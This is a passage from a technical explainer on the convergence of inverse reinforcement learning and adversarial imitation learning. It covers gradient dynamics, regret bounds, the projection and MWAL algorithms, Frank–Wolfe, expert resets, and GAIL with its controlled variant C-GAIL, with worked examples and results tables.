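The modulus is √0.96, or about 0.98. The players still circle, but the distance shrinks by about 2% a round, so about 13% of it is left after 100 rounds.

This penalty is very close to the entropy bonus from maximum-entropy IRL. For two actions, the entropy H is ln 2 − x²/2 minus much smaller terms, so adding a bonus of βH is nearly the same as subtracting a penalty of (β/2)x². With the exact bonus, the equilibrium reward is 0.21 instead of 0.2. The entropy term therefore selects among the rewards and policies that fit, and it can also make the gradient steps converge.

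The damping β has to be greater than the step size α, because only then is the squared modulus, 1 − αβ + α², below 1. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the players still spiral outwards, but more slowly than without damping.

Which player is penalised also matters. In the example, when only the learner is penalised, it still ends at the expert's 70%, because the reward player keeps adjusting w until the gap closes. If the reward player also has a penalty of (β/2)w², it stops a little early, and the equilibrium policy goes left only 66% of the time. Penalising the reward player alone leaves the policy at 70% and the equilibrium reward at zero.

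*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) applies damping to adversarial training in general. It classifies motion near an equilibrium by the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives that governs that motion. In the undamped two-action game, the eigenvalues are ±i, which is the boundary between stable and unstable motion. With β = 0.5, their real part becomes −0.25, so the motion is stable. The paper's method adds a friction term proportional to how fast the parameters are changing. On Dirac-GAN, a two-parameter test problem, this turned a persistent cycle into an inward spiral. However, the paper's theorem bounds the players' speed, and such friction can in principle bring them to rest away from the equilibrium.

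### Looking ahead

Ordinary gradient steps spiral outwards because each player reacts to where the other was, and by the time it has moved, the other has moved too. The extragradient method corrects for this by taking a trial step first. Both players compute where an ordinary step would take them, measure the gradients there, and then apply those gradients from their original positions. In the two-action game this gives

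```
[ 1 − α²     α    ]      eigenvalues  1 − α² ± αi
[  −α     1 − α²  ]
```

and, as Gidel and colleagues calculate, the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − α² + α⁴ each round. With α = 0.1 the distance falls by about 0.5% a round, leaving 61% after 100 rounds. That is slower than the damped version, but the equilibrium stays exactly where it was. Larger steps help up to a point: the best step size is about 0.71, which removes 13% of the distance every round, whereas simultaneous steps of that size would move the players away by 22%.

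The trial step doubles the number of gradients to compute, and in IRL each one may require running a new policy in the environment. Optimistic methods avoid the extra gradient by reusing the previous one. A player steps along 2g_t − g_{t−1} instead of the current gradient g_t. This is what the next gradient would be if it changed by the same amount again. In the two-action game with α = 0.1, this works about as well as the trial step, again removing 0.5% of the distance each round.

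Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, make the same substitution in regret matching, a family of methods for solving large games such as poker. They prove that with the reused information, the players' current strategies, not just their averages, converge to the set of equilibria in finite zero-sum matrix games. This holds whether the players move simultaneously or take turns.

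The guarantees are weaker when the gradients are noisy. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, point out that optimistic and extragradient methods can fail to converge even in games as simple as this one, unless they reduce the noise or use specially adjusted step sizes. An IRL learner estimates returns from a limited number of runs, so its gradients are always noisy.

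### Unequal step sizes

Another common remedy is to let one player learn faster than the other. Suppose the reward player's step is τ times the policy player's. For simultaneous steps without damping, the eigenvalues are 1 ± αi√τ. Their modulus exceeds 1 for every positive τ, so changing the ratio alters the speed and shape of the spiral, but the players still move outwards.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, explain when giving the players different step sizes helps them converge. Suppose each player controls one variable, and τ is the maximising player's step size divided by the minimising player's. When the steps are very small, stability requires a + τd to be positive, where a measures how strongly the minimising player's own objective pulls it back towards the equilibrium, and d measures the same for the maximising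 player. In the plain two-action game both are zero, so no τ works. Adding the penalty on the learner makes a equal to β, which is enough for stability at any τ when the steps are very small. With larger steps the ratio matters, and the players converge if τα is less than β, where α is the learner's step size. At α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, equal steps make the players spiral outwards, but if the reward player's steps are ten times smaller, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by 0.2% a round.

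The usual IRL loop takes this to the extreme, because the policy trains to completion between small reward steps. The fully trained learner is at x = w/β, so the reward player in effect faces an ordinary optimisation problem in w alone. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the distance shrinks by 20% a round with no rotation, but each round requires a full reinforcement learning run.

Without the penalty, the learner switches between always going left and always going right as w changes sign. Each round of going left lowers w by 0.06 and each round of going right raises it by 0.14, so w stays near zero and the learner goes left in 70% of rounds. The reward almost converges and the mixture of policies converges, but the latest policy never does.

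### Settling in the wrong place

Cycling and divergence are at least visible, because the players keep moving. It is harder to notice when training settles at a point that is not an equilibrium. Fiez and Ratliff give an example in four variables, two of which are enough to show how this happens:

f(x, y) = x²/4 + xy/2 + y²/8

Here the minimising player controls x and the maximising player controls y. At x = y = 0 both gradients are zero, but the maximising player could gain by moving y in either direction, so this point is not an equilibrium. If both players use the same small step size, they still converge to it, because the minimising player's pull towards zero is stronger than the maximising player's push away. If the maximising player learns more than twice as fast as the minimising player, the push is stronger than the pull and the point becomes unstable.

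More generally, Fiez and Ratliff prove that, apart from degenerate cases, a point where both gradients vanish stays stable for all sufficiently large ratios exactly when it is a strict local minmax point. At such a point, the faster player is at a strict local best response, and the slower player cannot gain from a small move once the faster player reacts. The linear games used so far have no false solutions of this kind away from the bounds, but games between neural networks can have them.

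Hsieh and colleagues found a different problem in games only slightly more complex than the two-action one. Some of these games have a cycle that attracts the players from nearly everywhere and contains no stationary point. In the two-action game, the size of the orbit depends on the starting point, and a trial step is enough to escape it. In these games, extragradient and alternating methods end up on the attracting cycle too. In other examples, a good solution is stable but an unstable cycle surrounds it, so noise tends to push the players away before they reach it. Success on the two-action game is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on other games.

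Even a true equilibrium can be a bad result if the learner cannot copy the expert. Christiano imagines a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star that the learner cannot collect. The classifier may learn to label anyone who collects a star as human. The learner may then spend its time chasing stars and score very few points, although it could have scored as well as the human. Christiano suggests changing the demonstrations: the human inspects the classifier, stops collecting stars, and lets it train again. Changing the step sizes would not help, because the players are already at an equilibrium.

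## Which update rules converge, and what is it that converges?

Most convergence guarantees for IRL rest on one argument about regret, the amount by which a player does worse than its best fixed strategy in hindsight. A no-regret method makes the regret per round go to zero, whatever the other player does. If both players have low regret per round, the average of their strategies is close to equilibrium. The argument doesn't guarantee that their strategies in the final round are.

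### From regret to equilibrium

Suppose the players have finished N rounds, with policies π_1, …, π_N and rewards r_1, …, r_N. Let π̄ be the even mixture of the policies and r̄ the average of the rewards, and write "avg" for an average over the rounds. The regrets per round are

```
reward player:   ρ_r = max over r of avg L(π_t, r)  −  avg L(π_t, r_t)
policy player:   ρ_π = avg L(π_t, r_t)  −  min over π of avg L(π, r_t)
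```

A run of the mixture is a run of one of the N policies, picked at random, so its gap under any reward is the average of their gaps. The first definition therefore becomes

max over r of L(π̄, r) = avg L(π_t, r_t) + ρ_r

In words, the mixture's worst-case gap is the average gap during training plus the reward player's regret.

The policy player's regret limits the average gap during training. The expert's policy has a gap of zero under every reward. If the learner could have played that policy, the minimum in the second definition is at most zero, so the average gap is at most ρ_π. The mixture's worst-case gap is then at most ρ_r + ρ_π. With regrets of 0.02 and 0.03 per round, the mixture falls at most 0.05 short of the expert under every reward in R.

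Adding the two definitions gives an exact result. The gap is linear in the reward, so avg L(π, r_t) equals L(π, r̄), and

max over r of L(π̄, r) − min over π of L(π, r̄) = ρ_r + ρ_π

The left side is the duality gap of the average pair (π̄, r̄), so this pair approaches equilibrium exactly as fast as the sum of the regrets shrinks.

A player who sees the other's current move and best-responds to it does at least as well in every round as any fixed strategy, so its regret is zero or negative. Only the other player then needs a no-regret method. In the four-move cycle, both players best-respond, but the reward player responds to the previous round's policy. The reward player's regret is 1.4 per round and the policy player's is −1. These sum to a duality gap of 0.4, which does not shrink to zero.

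### Why small steps give low regret

The two-action game shows how a gradient method keeps its regret low. Let g_t = 2(0.7 − p_t) be the slope of the gap with respect to w in round t, and let w* be any fixed alternative. The reward player moves w by αg_t and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping can only bring w closer to w*, so

(w_{t+1} − w*)² ≤ (w_t − w*)² − 2αg_t(w* − w_t) + α²g_t²

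The product g_t(w* − w_t) is what the player lost in that round by not playing w*. Any such loss therefore also moves w towards w*, apart from the small last term. Summing over the rounds cancels all the squared distances except the first and last, which leaves

total regret ≤ (w_1 − w*)²/(2α) + (α/2) Σ g_t²

If w starts at 0, the first term is at most 1/(2α). The slope is at most 1.4 in magnitude, so the second term is at most 0.98αN. Setting α = 1/(1.4√N) makes these two bounds equal and gives a regret of at most 1.4/√N per round, which is 0.14 after 100 rounds and 0.014 after 10,000. Martin Zinkevich proved the general form of this bound in 2003, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour apply it to rewards that are linear in features.

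A reward player who picks the best reward against all past policies has no such guarantee. In the ten-round example with that rule, the mixture of policies correctly went left 70% of the time. But the reward player chose w = 1 in seven rounds and w = −1 in three, and a policy trained on the average reward, w = 0.4, would always go left. The regulariser in the standard form of IRL prevents these jumps between extremes, which makes it a no-regret method.

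### Primal and dual methods

Swamy and colleagues sort IRL algorithms by which player uses the no-regret method.

| | Reward player | Policy player | Regret left to bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | No-regret method | Best response to the current reward | ρ_r |
| Primal | Best response to the current policy | No-regret method | ρ_π |

Most IRL algorithms are dual, including maximum-entropy IRL. Swamy and colleagues list Syed and Schapire's algorithm as primal, but its pseudocode fits their definition of dual. Swamy and colleagues' own primal version still solves a full reinforcement learning problem every round.

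### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng gave one of the first algorithms with a convergence proof. It keeps a mixture of policies, and m denotes the mixture's feature expectations.

```
choose any policy and set m to its feature expectations
repeat:
    w ← μ(π_E) − m
    stop if the length of w is at most ε
    π ← best policy for the reward w · φ
    m ← the point nearest μ(π_E) on the line through m and μ(π)
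```

When the weight vector has limited length, the first line of the loop computes the reward player's best response to the mixture, up to scaling. The last line sets the new policy's share of the mixture. For example, moving m a quarter of the way towards μ(π) means playing the new policy a quarter of the time and multiplying the older policies' shares by three quarters.

In the earlier driving example, the expert scores 0.5 on both speed and safety, and the policies A, B and C score (0.9, 0.3), (0.3, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.2). Starting from A, the algorithm matches the expert after training two policies.

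| Mixture | m | Distance to expert | w | Best policy for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.45 | (−0.4, 0.2) | B |
| 1/2 A, 1/2 B | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.14 | (−0.1, −0.1) | C |
| 3/8 A, 3/8 B, 1/4 C | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) | – |

The algorithm treats the second row's surplus over the expert as an error and removes it by adding the poor policy C.

Larger problems need more rounds, and the geometry gives a limit on how many. Let d be the distance from m to the expert. The new policy scores at least as well as the expert on w, so measured along w its point is level with the expert or beyond it. That point is also at most D = √k/(1 − γ) away from m, where k is the number of features and each feature lies between 0 and 1. The line from m to the new point therefore makes an angle with w whose cosine is at least d/D, and the nearest point on it is at most

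d √(1 − d²/D²)

from the expert. Progress is guaranteed every round, but it becomes very slow once d is much smaller than D. Abbeel and Ng use a slightly looser factor and get a bound of order

(k / ((1 − γ)²ε²)) · ln(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

so the number of rounds grows like k ln k in the number of features. Their max-margin version has the same bound. It chooses the weights that put the expert furthest ahead of every policy found so far, which takes a quadratic program, whereas the projection needs only a few vector operations.

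In practice the algorithm can do much better than this bound. Abbeel and Ng used 30 iterations for each driving style in a simulator with 15 features, and the learned policies reproduced all five demonstrated styles.

### Multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire's algorithm, multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning (MWAL), is a dual method. Features now lie between −1 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

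```
b ← 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / N))
W(i) ← 1 for every feature i
repeat N times:
    w(i) ← W(i) / (sum of all W)
    π ← best policy for the reward w · φ
    estimate μ(π)
    G(i) ← ((1 − γ)(μ_i(π) − μ_i(π_E)) + 2) / 4
    W(i) ← W(i) · b^G(i)
return the even mixture of the N policies
```

G(i) rescales the learner's lead on feature i to a number between 0 and 1. Since b is less than 1, every W shrinks, but W shrinks fastest for features where the learner is ahead. After normalisation, more of the weight is on features where the learner is behind.

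In the driving example with N = 100 and γ = 0, so that later steps don't count, b is about 0.89. The weights start equal, so A and B tie. If the learner plays A, the weight on speed falls to 0.496 and the weight on safety rises to 0.504, which makes B the better policy. Playing B restores equal weights. The algorithm therefore alternates between A and B, and after any even number of rounds its mixture is the equilibrium that beats the expert by 0.1.

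Let v be the value of Syed and Schapire's game, which is 0.1 in the driving example. They guarantee, with high probability, that the mixture's return under the true reward is at least the expert's return plus v, minus ε, provided that

N ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

For ε′(1 − γ) = 0.1, the right side is 450 ln k, which gives 1,037 rounds for 10 features and 3,109 for 1,000. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with k because each feature starts with 1/k of the total weight, and multiplicative updates can raise that share to nearly 1 in a number of rounds proportional to ln k.

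The quantity ε′ is what remains of the permitted shortfall ε after subtracting the other errors, divided by three:

ε′ = (ε − 2ε_F − ε_P − 2ε_H − 2ε_R/(1 − γ)) / 3

Here ε_P is how far the inner step's policy falls short of the best one, and ε_F is the error in estimating that policy's feature expectations. The error ε_H comes from cutting demonstrations short, and ε_R is the part of the true reward that the features cannot express.

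With γ = 0.99 and 10 features, returns lie between −100 and 100. If we allow a shortfall of 30 and there are no other errors, ε′ is 10 and the bound is 1,037 rounds. If the inner step falls short by 6, with ε_F = 1, ε_H = 0.5 and ε_R = 0.01, these errors use up 11 of the 30, which lowers ε′ to 6.3 and raises the bound to 2,584 rounds. Each demonstration must also last at least 530 steps to keep ε_H at 0.5. If the errors used up all 30, the theorem would give no guarantee for any number of rounds.

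We can compare the projection algorithm at the same total shortfall of 0.3/(1 − γ). Abbeel and Ng set aside half of it for errors in estimating the expert's features, and the explicit formula in their proof then gives the figures below.

| Features | Projection algorithm | MWAL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 2,700 rounds | 1,037 rounds |
| 1,000 | about 476,000 rounds | 3,109 rounds |

The projection algorithm's stronger guarantee explains part of this difference. It makes the whole vector of differences short, while MWAL only limits the learner's deficit on each feature. If a learner is 0.01 behind on each of 1,000 features, its distance from the expert is 0.32, but its weighted deficit is only 0.01 for any weights that sum to 1. The weaker guarantee is enough if the true reward's weights meet Syed and Schapire's assumptions.

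### The projection algorithm as Frank–Wolfe

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019), Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues found that the projection algorithm is a special case of the Frank–Wolfe method, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. The method minimises a smooth convex function over a convex set. Each round, it finds a point in the set that minimises a linear approximation of the function, then moves part of the way towards that point.

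Here the set contains the feature expectations of all mixed policies, and each corner comes from a deterministic policy. The function is half the squared distance to the expert's feature expectations, μ(π_E). Its gradient at m is m − μ(π_E), so minimizing the linear approximation means finding the policy with the highest return under w = μ(π_E) − m, which is the inner step of IRL. The method suits this problem because listing the corners is infeasible, but a reinforcement learning algorithm can find the best one for a given w.

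The standard analysis of Frank–Wolfe removes the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's bound, leaving a bound on the number of rounds proportional to k/((1 − γ)²ε²). Zahavy and colleagues also show how to improve the dependence on ε. An ordinary step scales down all the older policies by the same factor, so a bad policy from an early round keeps some weight in the mixture. Their variant can instead take an away step, which removes weight from the policy that pulls the mixture furthest in the wrong direction.

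With away steps, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round on average, so the number of rounds needed grows like ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². The factor depends on C, a distance between the set's faces and the corners outside them. If (1 − γ)C is 0.1 and there are 10 features, the guarantee requires about 37,000 rounds to cut the distance to the expert tenfold. The next tenfold cut takes another 37,000 rounds, whereas under the 1/ε² bound it would multiply the total by 100. Zahavy and colleagues had no way to bound C from the properties of the environment. On a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator, the away-step version did clearly better, and its advantage grew when they spent more computation on the inner step.

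### Updating the policy a little at a time

All of these algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem in each round. The regret argument doesn't require that, because both players can use no-regret methods. Shani and colleagues update the policy and the reward once after each episode. Written with rewards instead of their costs, the updates are

```
π(a | s)  ←  proportional to  π(a | s) · exp(η Q(s, a))
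r(s, a)   ←  r(s, a) + α (expert's visits − learner's visits),  clipped to [0, 1]
```

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking a in s and then following the current policy. The policy update is the multiplicative-weights rule again, applied to the actions in each state. It needs only an estimate of how good the current policy's actions are, not the best policy for the current reward.

The learner does not know the environment's dynamics, so the estimate of Q includes a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Exploring can help even a learner that only has to follow an expert, because with few demonstrations it cannot estimate the dynamics well, even in states the expert reaches. Shani and colleagues tested their method with and without the bonus on a small problem, using 400 random seeds for each number of demonstrations. Regret was consistently lower with the bonus, even when the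 learner started with a dynamics model estimated from the demonstrations.

For tasks of T steps with S states and A actions, their bound on the average worst-case gap over N episodes is, up to constants and logarithms,

√(T⁴S²A/N) + √(T³SA/n)

where n is the number of demonstrations. The first term is the two players' regret. The second comes from using a sample in place of the expert's true visit frequencies, and more training does not reduce it. The bound counts every episode, including the poor ones at the start, so it also limits how badly the learner behaves while it is learning.

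### Averaging the rewards instead

The algorithms so far return a mixture of policies, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour apply the same argument to the average reward in the entropy-regularised game. They score a reward by how far the best regularised learner can outdo the expert under it, and look for the reward with the lowest score. If the set of rewards is convex, the average reward's score is within ρ_r + ρ_π of the lowest possible. When both players' total regrets grow like √N, this bound shrinks like 1/√N.

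With unlimited demonstrations, the excess score equals β times the increase, relative to the best reward in the class, in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's runs and those of the soft-optimal policy. A user can therefore average the rewards, train one policy on the result, and discard the mixture. In the two-action game, this works only with the entropy bonus, because the average reward approaches zero without the bonus.

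Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the entropy bonus can increase the learner's shortfall by up to β times the range of the entropy. With 20 steps and 4 actions, the entropy ranges from 0 to 27.7, so β = 0.01 adds at most 0.28. But the score constrains the policy less when β is small. An excess score of 0.01 allows an extra divergence of 0.01 when β is 1, and of 1 when β is 0.01.

Solving the regularised problem almost exactly in each round can keep the policy player's regret low, but it brings back the nested loop. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour would prefer small policy updates. They cite √N regret bounds for such updates in small finite environments and in environments with linear structure, but those bounds give guarantees for the average policy in the unregularised game.

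### The final policy and the true reward

Under the true reward, at least one policy in MWAL's mixture does at least as well as the mixture, because an average cannot exceed all of its members. But nobody knows which one, since A is better if only speed matters and B is better if only safety does. Both policies appear in every pair of rounds, so the last round could produce either.

It isn't necessary to keep every policy in the mixture. Abbeel and Ng point out that k + 1 policies are always enough to reproduce a mixture's feature expectations, where k is the number of features. With 10 features, 11 policies can replace the 1,037 that MWAL produces.

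These algorithms are not guaranteed to recover the true reward either. In the projection algorithm, w is the remaining difference between the expert and the mixture, so it shrinks to zero as the match improves, and its final direction depends on the error that remains. Abbeel and Ng's weights mostly made intuitive sense, with negative weights on collisions for a careful driver. But in one demonstration the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, hitting any that were in the way. The learned weight on collisions was slightly positive, which rewards hitting cars, although the driver had only ignored them.

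### The cost of the inner step

The bounds on the number of rounds treat solving a reinforcement learning problem as a single operation, but Swamy and colleagues prove that this operation can take exponential time. Their proof uses a tree in which every action leads to a new branch. The expert always takes the leftmost branch, and each reward function in R is 1 at one leaf and 0 everywhere else. The learner can't tell where the reward is until it reaches the right leaf, so it may have to visit all A^T leaves. Training on the average of past rewards doesn't help, because some leaves may have a higher average reward than others and the learner still has to find the best one.

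Small policy updates do not avoid this problem. Shani and colleagues' bound grows with the number of states, and the tree has exponentially many states.

The search doesn't use the demonstrations, which already show where the expert went. Swamy and colleagues therefore start some of the learner's training runs in states from the demonstrations. Their first method works backwards, starting the learner in states the expert reached at the last step and choosing a policy for that step. It then does the same for the step before, keeping the later policy fixed, and so on back to the start. Each stage requires choosing one action instead of searching through whole paths. Apart from a logarithmic factor that depends on the numbers of policies and rewards, the total number of interactions grows like T⁴A². Doubling the length of the task multiplies T⁴ by 16 but squares A^T.

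A second method trains one policy for all steps. It resets the learner to an expert state from a random time, tries a random action, and follows the current policy to the end of the run. These runs show which actions lead to good outcomes from the expert's states. A no-regret algorithm then updates the policy using all the data collected so far.

Resets also work in the dual form, although the inner step may then miss the best policy for the current reward, because that policy might visit states the expert never reached. But the mixture's worst-case gap is the average gap during training plus the reward player's regret, so the learner only has to do as well as the expert on each round's reward, not find the best response.

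Resets worsen the bound on the loss from one proportional to T, as for ordinary IRL, to one proportional to T², as for behavioural cloning. In the cliff example with 100 steps, only one reset in a hundred starts at the top of the cliff, so a fall from there adds little to the training error even though it ruins the rest of the run.

Resets can still do better than cloning when the learner can prepare for its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues describe a world with three rows, where the learner earns reward in the top two and the expert always stays in the middle. Suppose the learner's policy for the second step slips down a row 10% of the time, and the learner never moves back up. A cloned first step goes straight ahead, as the expert did, and the risk of slipping lowers the learner's reward by about 10 units on average over 100 steps. A first step trained by running the later policies goes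 up instead, so a slip only takes the learner back to the middle row.

Their practical algorithm, FILTER, mixes expert resets with ordinary starts. Its guarantee is the smaller of the two bounds, each with its own training error. With 25 demonstrations per task, FILTER found strong policies significantly faster than standard IRL on four of five simulated tasks. Resetting half of the time worked best for walking and running, while resetting every time worked best in mazes, where exploration is hardest. These resets require a simulator that can start from any chosen state, which a physical robot usually cannot do.

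## What goes wrong when both players are neural networks?

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon proposed in 2016, plays the game with two neural networks. One network is the policy. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that tells expert behaviour from learner behaviour and whose output serves as the reward. Here D(s, a) is its estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the learner. (Some papers swap the labels.) Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, write its objective as

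V(D, π) = E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_πE[log(1 − D(s, a))]

The discriminator raises V, while the policy player lowers V's first term minus an entropy bonus λH(π), so the policy's reward for each step is −log D(s, a). An action that the discriminator scores as very likely the learner's, with D = 0.9, gets a reward of 0.11, while one that looks like the expert's, with D = 0.1, gets 2.30.

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator compares visit frequencies:

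D(s, a) = d_π(s, a) / (d_π(s, a) + d_E(s, a))

If the learner takes an action three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If it takes the action a third as often, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The learner therefore earns more reward by increasing the actions it takes less often than the expert. Once the frequencies match, D is 0.5 everywhere and every action earns 0.69.

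GAIL's objective is the imitation gap with a penalty. Writing r = −log D and rearranging gives

V(D, π) = L(π, r) − E_πE[ −log D − log(1 − D) ]

The bracket is smallest at D = 1/2 and grows without limit as D approaches 0 or 1, so the penalty discourages extreme rewards.

The training loop is short:

```
repeat:
    run the current policy and record its states and actions
    take a few gradient steps on D to raise V
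    give each recorded step the reward −log D(s, a)
    take one limited policy step towards higher reward
```

The last line replaces the full inner loop of IRL. It typically uses trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both limit how far the action probabilities can move in one update. Each round requires one batch of runs instead of solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

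### Which assumptions fail

This saving, together with the use of networks, removes the assumptions behind the convergence proofs in the previous section.

| The proofs assume | GAIL does |
|---|---|
| A payoff that is linear or convex in what each player adjusts | Adjusts network weights, which affect the payoff in complicated ways |
| A best response from one player and low regret from the other, or low regret from both | Takes a few gradient steps for each player, with no bound on regret |
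| A mixture of all the policies, or an average of the rewards, as output | Keeps the latest policy network |

The regret bound that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use for the reward player requires a payoff that is linear in a bounded list of weights. If the reward player is a neural network, a gradient step can lower its loss in the current round without limiting its regret over all rounds. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the standard convex theory therefore doesn't cover the alternating gradient methods used in practice.

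Averaging is also harder, because averaging the weights of two policy networks can produce a network that behaves like neither policy. A user who wants the mixture therefore has to store the individual networks. Abbeel and Ng could reduce a mixture to k + 1 policies because they used k fixed features, but a discriminator that changes every round doesn't provide a fixed set of features.

Cai, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning*, expect GAIL to be less stable than the image-generating networks that inspired it. An image generator can be trained with gradients directly from the discriminator, whereas a policy has to learn from sampled runs which of its actions led to a higher reward. This step is already unreliable, and an ill-behaved intermediate reward makes it worse.

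### Entropy pushes the learner away from the expert

More surprisingly, Luo and colleagues prove that GAIL's training dynamics cannot in general converge to the state in which the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. This result does not depend on limited data or small networks.

Their proof assumes that the players can adjust the functions D and π freely, and analyzes training in the limit of very small steps. In the desired state, the discriminator's rate of change is zero, but the policy's is not, because every action earns the same reward and the entropy bonus still favors randomness. Even a learner that started as a perfect copy of the expert would therefore drift away. Setting λ to zero removes the drift, but Luo and colleagues want to keep the bonus because it encourages exploration and prevents overfitting.

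The two-action game shows how large the effect is. Suppose the expert again goes left 70% of the time and the discriminator is always optimal for the current policy. At equilibrium, the extra reward for going left must balance the entropy bonus for going right more often. The learner then goes left 67% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 57% of the time with λ = 1.

The theorem allows training to converge, but not to the expert. In this small game, the policy's loss is convex and the discriminator's objective is strictly concave, so training settles at 67% if the gradient steps are small enough. The entropy term therefore explains a bias towards randomness, but not the swings that users see in GAIL's training curves.

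### Why the same bonus helps elsewhere

In the linear version of the two-action game, the reward offset the entropy bonus, so the equilibrium policy still went left exactly 70% of the time. That reward could stay in place because every reward gives the reward player the same payoff once the policy matches the expert.

GAIL's discriminator can't do this, because when the two policies match, its loss is minimized only by an output of one half everywhere, which gives every action the same reward. The bias comes from combining an entropy bonus for the policy with a penalty that pulls the reward back to a constant, as in the linear game with a penalty on both players.

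If the reward can offset the entropy bonus, the bonus also simplifies the optimisation. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) uses this simplification for very large populations of interacting agents, with a reward linear in its weights. Each reward has a unique optimal policy, and substituting that policy into the objective leaves a convex function of the weights, which ordinary gradient descent can minimise.

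### Adding a controller

Luo and colleagues take their remedy from control theory, where a controller is an extra term that steers a system to a chosen state and keeps it there. They add one such term to each player's dynamics. The discriminator's term is −k(D − 1/2), which pulls its output D towards 1/2 with strength k. The policy's term cancels the drift at the expert's policy.

With both terms, players who start close enough to the desired state provably converge to it, for suitable values of the constants. The proof covers a "one-step" version of GAIL, in which each run is a single decision. It also lets each action's probability change separately, without requiring the probabilities to add up to one. In that simplified system, the desired state is not at rest even when λ is zero, so part of what the controller cancels comes from the simplification.

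The policy's term also contains the expert's action probabilities, which are what the learner is trying to find. The practical algorithm, C-GAIL, therefore drops this term and only subtracts

(k/2)(D(s, a) − 1/2)²

from the discriminator's objective, averaged over the learner's and the expert's data. Luo and colleagues point out that this version has no convergence guarantee, even for a single decision.

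The penalty doesn't remove the entropy bias either. Pulling D towards one half flattens the reward, which gives the entropy bonus more influence. In the two-action game with λ = 0.1, a penalty with k = 10 moves the equilibrium from 67% to 62%. Any practical benefit probably comes from damping the discriminator's movements, as the penalties did in the linear game.

Even so, Luo and colleagues measured a considerable benefit in final scores on simulated robots and Atari games. The table gives averages and standard deviations over repeated runs.

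| Task | Expert | GAIL | C-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 2,408 | 2,087 ± 187 | 2,411 ± 21 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,465 | 3,293 ± 239 | 3,435 ± 50 |
| Walker | 2,631 | 2,589 ± 121 | 2,633 ± 12 |
| Pong | 21 | −2 ± 18 | 0 ± 9 |
| Q*bert | 599 | −7 ± 25 | 429 ± 13 |
| Seaquest | 1,840 | 1,474 ± 202 | 1,389 ± 80 |
| Hero | 27,814 | 13,943 ± 67 | 23,913 ± 33 |

On the robots, plain GAIL was already close to the expert, and C-GAIL's main effect was to make results vary much less between runs. On Atari, C-GAIL scored far higher than GAIL on Q*bert and Hero and slightly lower on Seaquest, and neither method learned to play Pong well.

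They also added the penalty to GAIL-DAC, a variant that reuses old runs to save data. With four demonstrations, the gradient steps needed to reach 95% of the return fell from 510,000 to 60,000 on a hopping robot, but only from 430,000 to 410,000 on the walker. By the end of training, the learner's distribution of states was less than half as far from the expert's on all five robots.

A third comparison, with a discriminator based on a diffusion model, shows why return alone is a poor measure of convergence. On Ant, the expert scored 4,228 and the uncontrolled learner 5,143. The controlled learner, trained with the penalty, scored 4,207, which is lower but closer to the expert's return.

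### A discriminator that is too strong or too weak

The discriminator has the easier task, so it can improve faster than the policy. Suppose it can recognise nearly all of the policy's behaviour, and gives D = 0.999 to a bad action and D = 0.99 to a slightly better one. The actions then earn rewards of 0.001 and 0.010. This difference of 0.009 is easy to lose in the noise of sampled runs, so the policy gets very little guidance when it most needs to improve.

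A weak discriminator causes a different problem. If D stays near one half, every action gets a reward of about 0.69, regardless of how the expert behaves. In a task of fixed length, this constant reward gives the learner no signal. If the episode ends when the learner fails, it rewards survival, and a learner that lasts 100 steps longer collects about 69 extra points without imitating the expert. In some tasks, surviving is also what the expert was doing, which can make a poor discriminator look good.

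A discriminator can also be too strong for the amount of data. Given four demonstrations, a large enough network can memorise them and tell them apart from fresh runs of the expert's policy. A learner that matched the expert perfectly would still get a low reward. Chen and colleagues prove that the measured distance between learner and expert reflects the learner's distance from the expert's true behaviour only if the class of rewards is not too complex. For a network, their error bound grows roughly in proportion to its width and shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded steps. Keeping the same bound after doubling the width therefore requires about four times as much data.

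Making the reward class smaller weakens the discriminator again, because a simple class may contain no reward function that separates two quite different policies. Chen and colleagues conclude that the class must be diverse enough to identify the expert and simple enough to generalise. C-GAIL's penalty limits the discriminator's confidence, which is one way to adjust this balance without changing the network.

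### Old data

Running a robot or a simulator is expensive, so some variants store the learner's earlier runs and train on them again. This requires fewer new runs, but each player may then be training against an outdated version of its opponent.

A discriminator trained on all the stored data compares the expert with a mixture of past policies. In the two-action game, responding to the whole history improved the mixture, but the latest policy, which GAIL keeps, kept switching between extremes. The policy player has a similar problem if it reuses old estimates of its actions' value, because those estimates may be based on a reward that the discriminator has since replaced.

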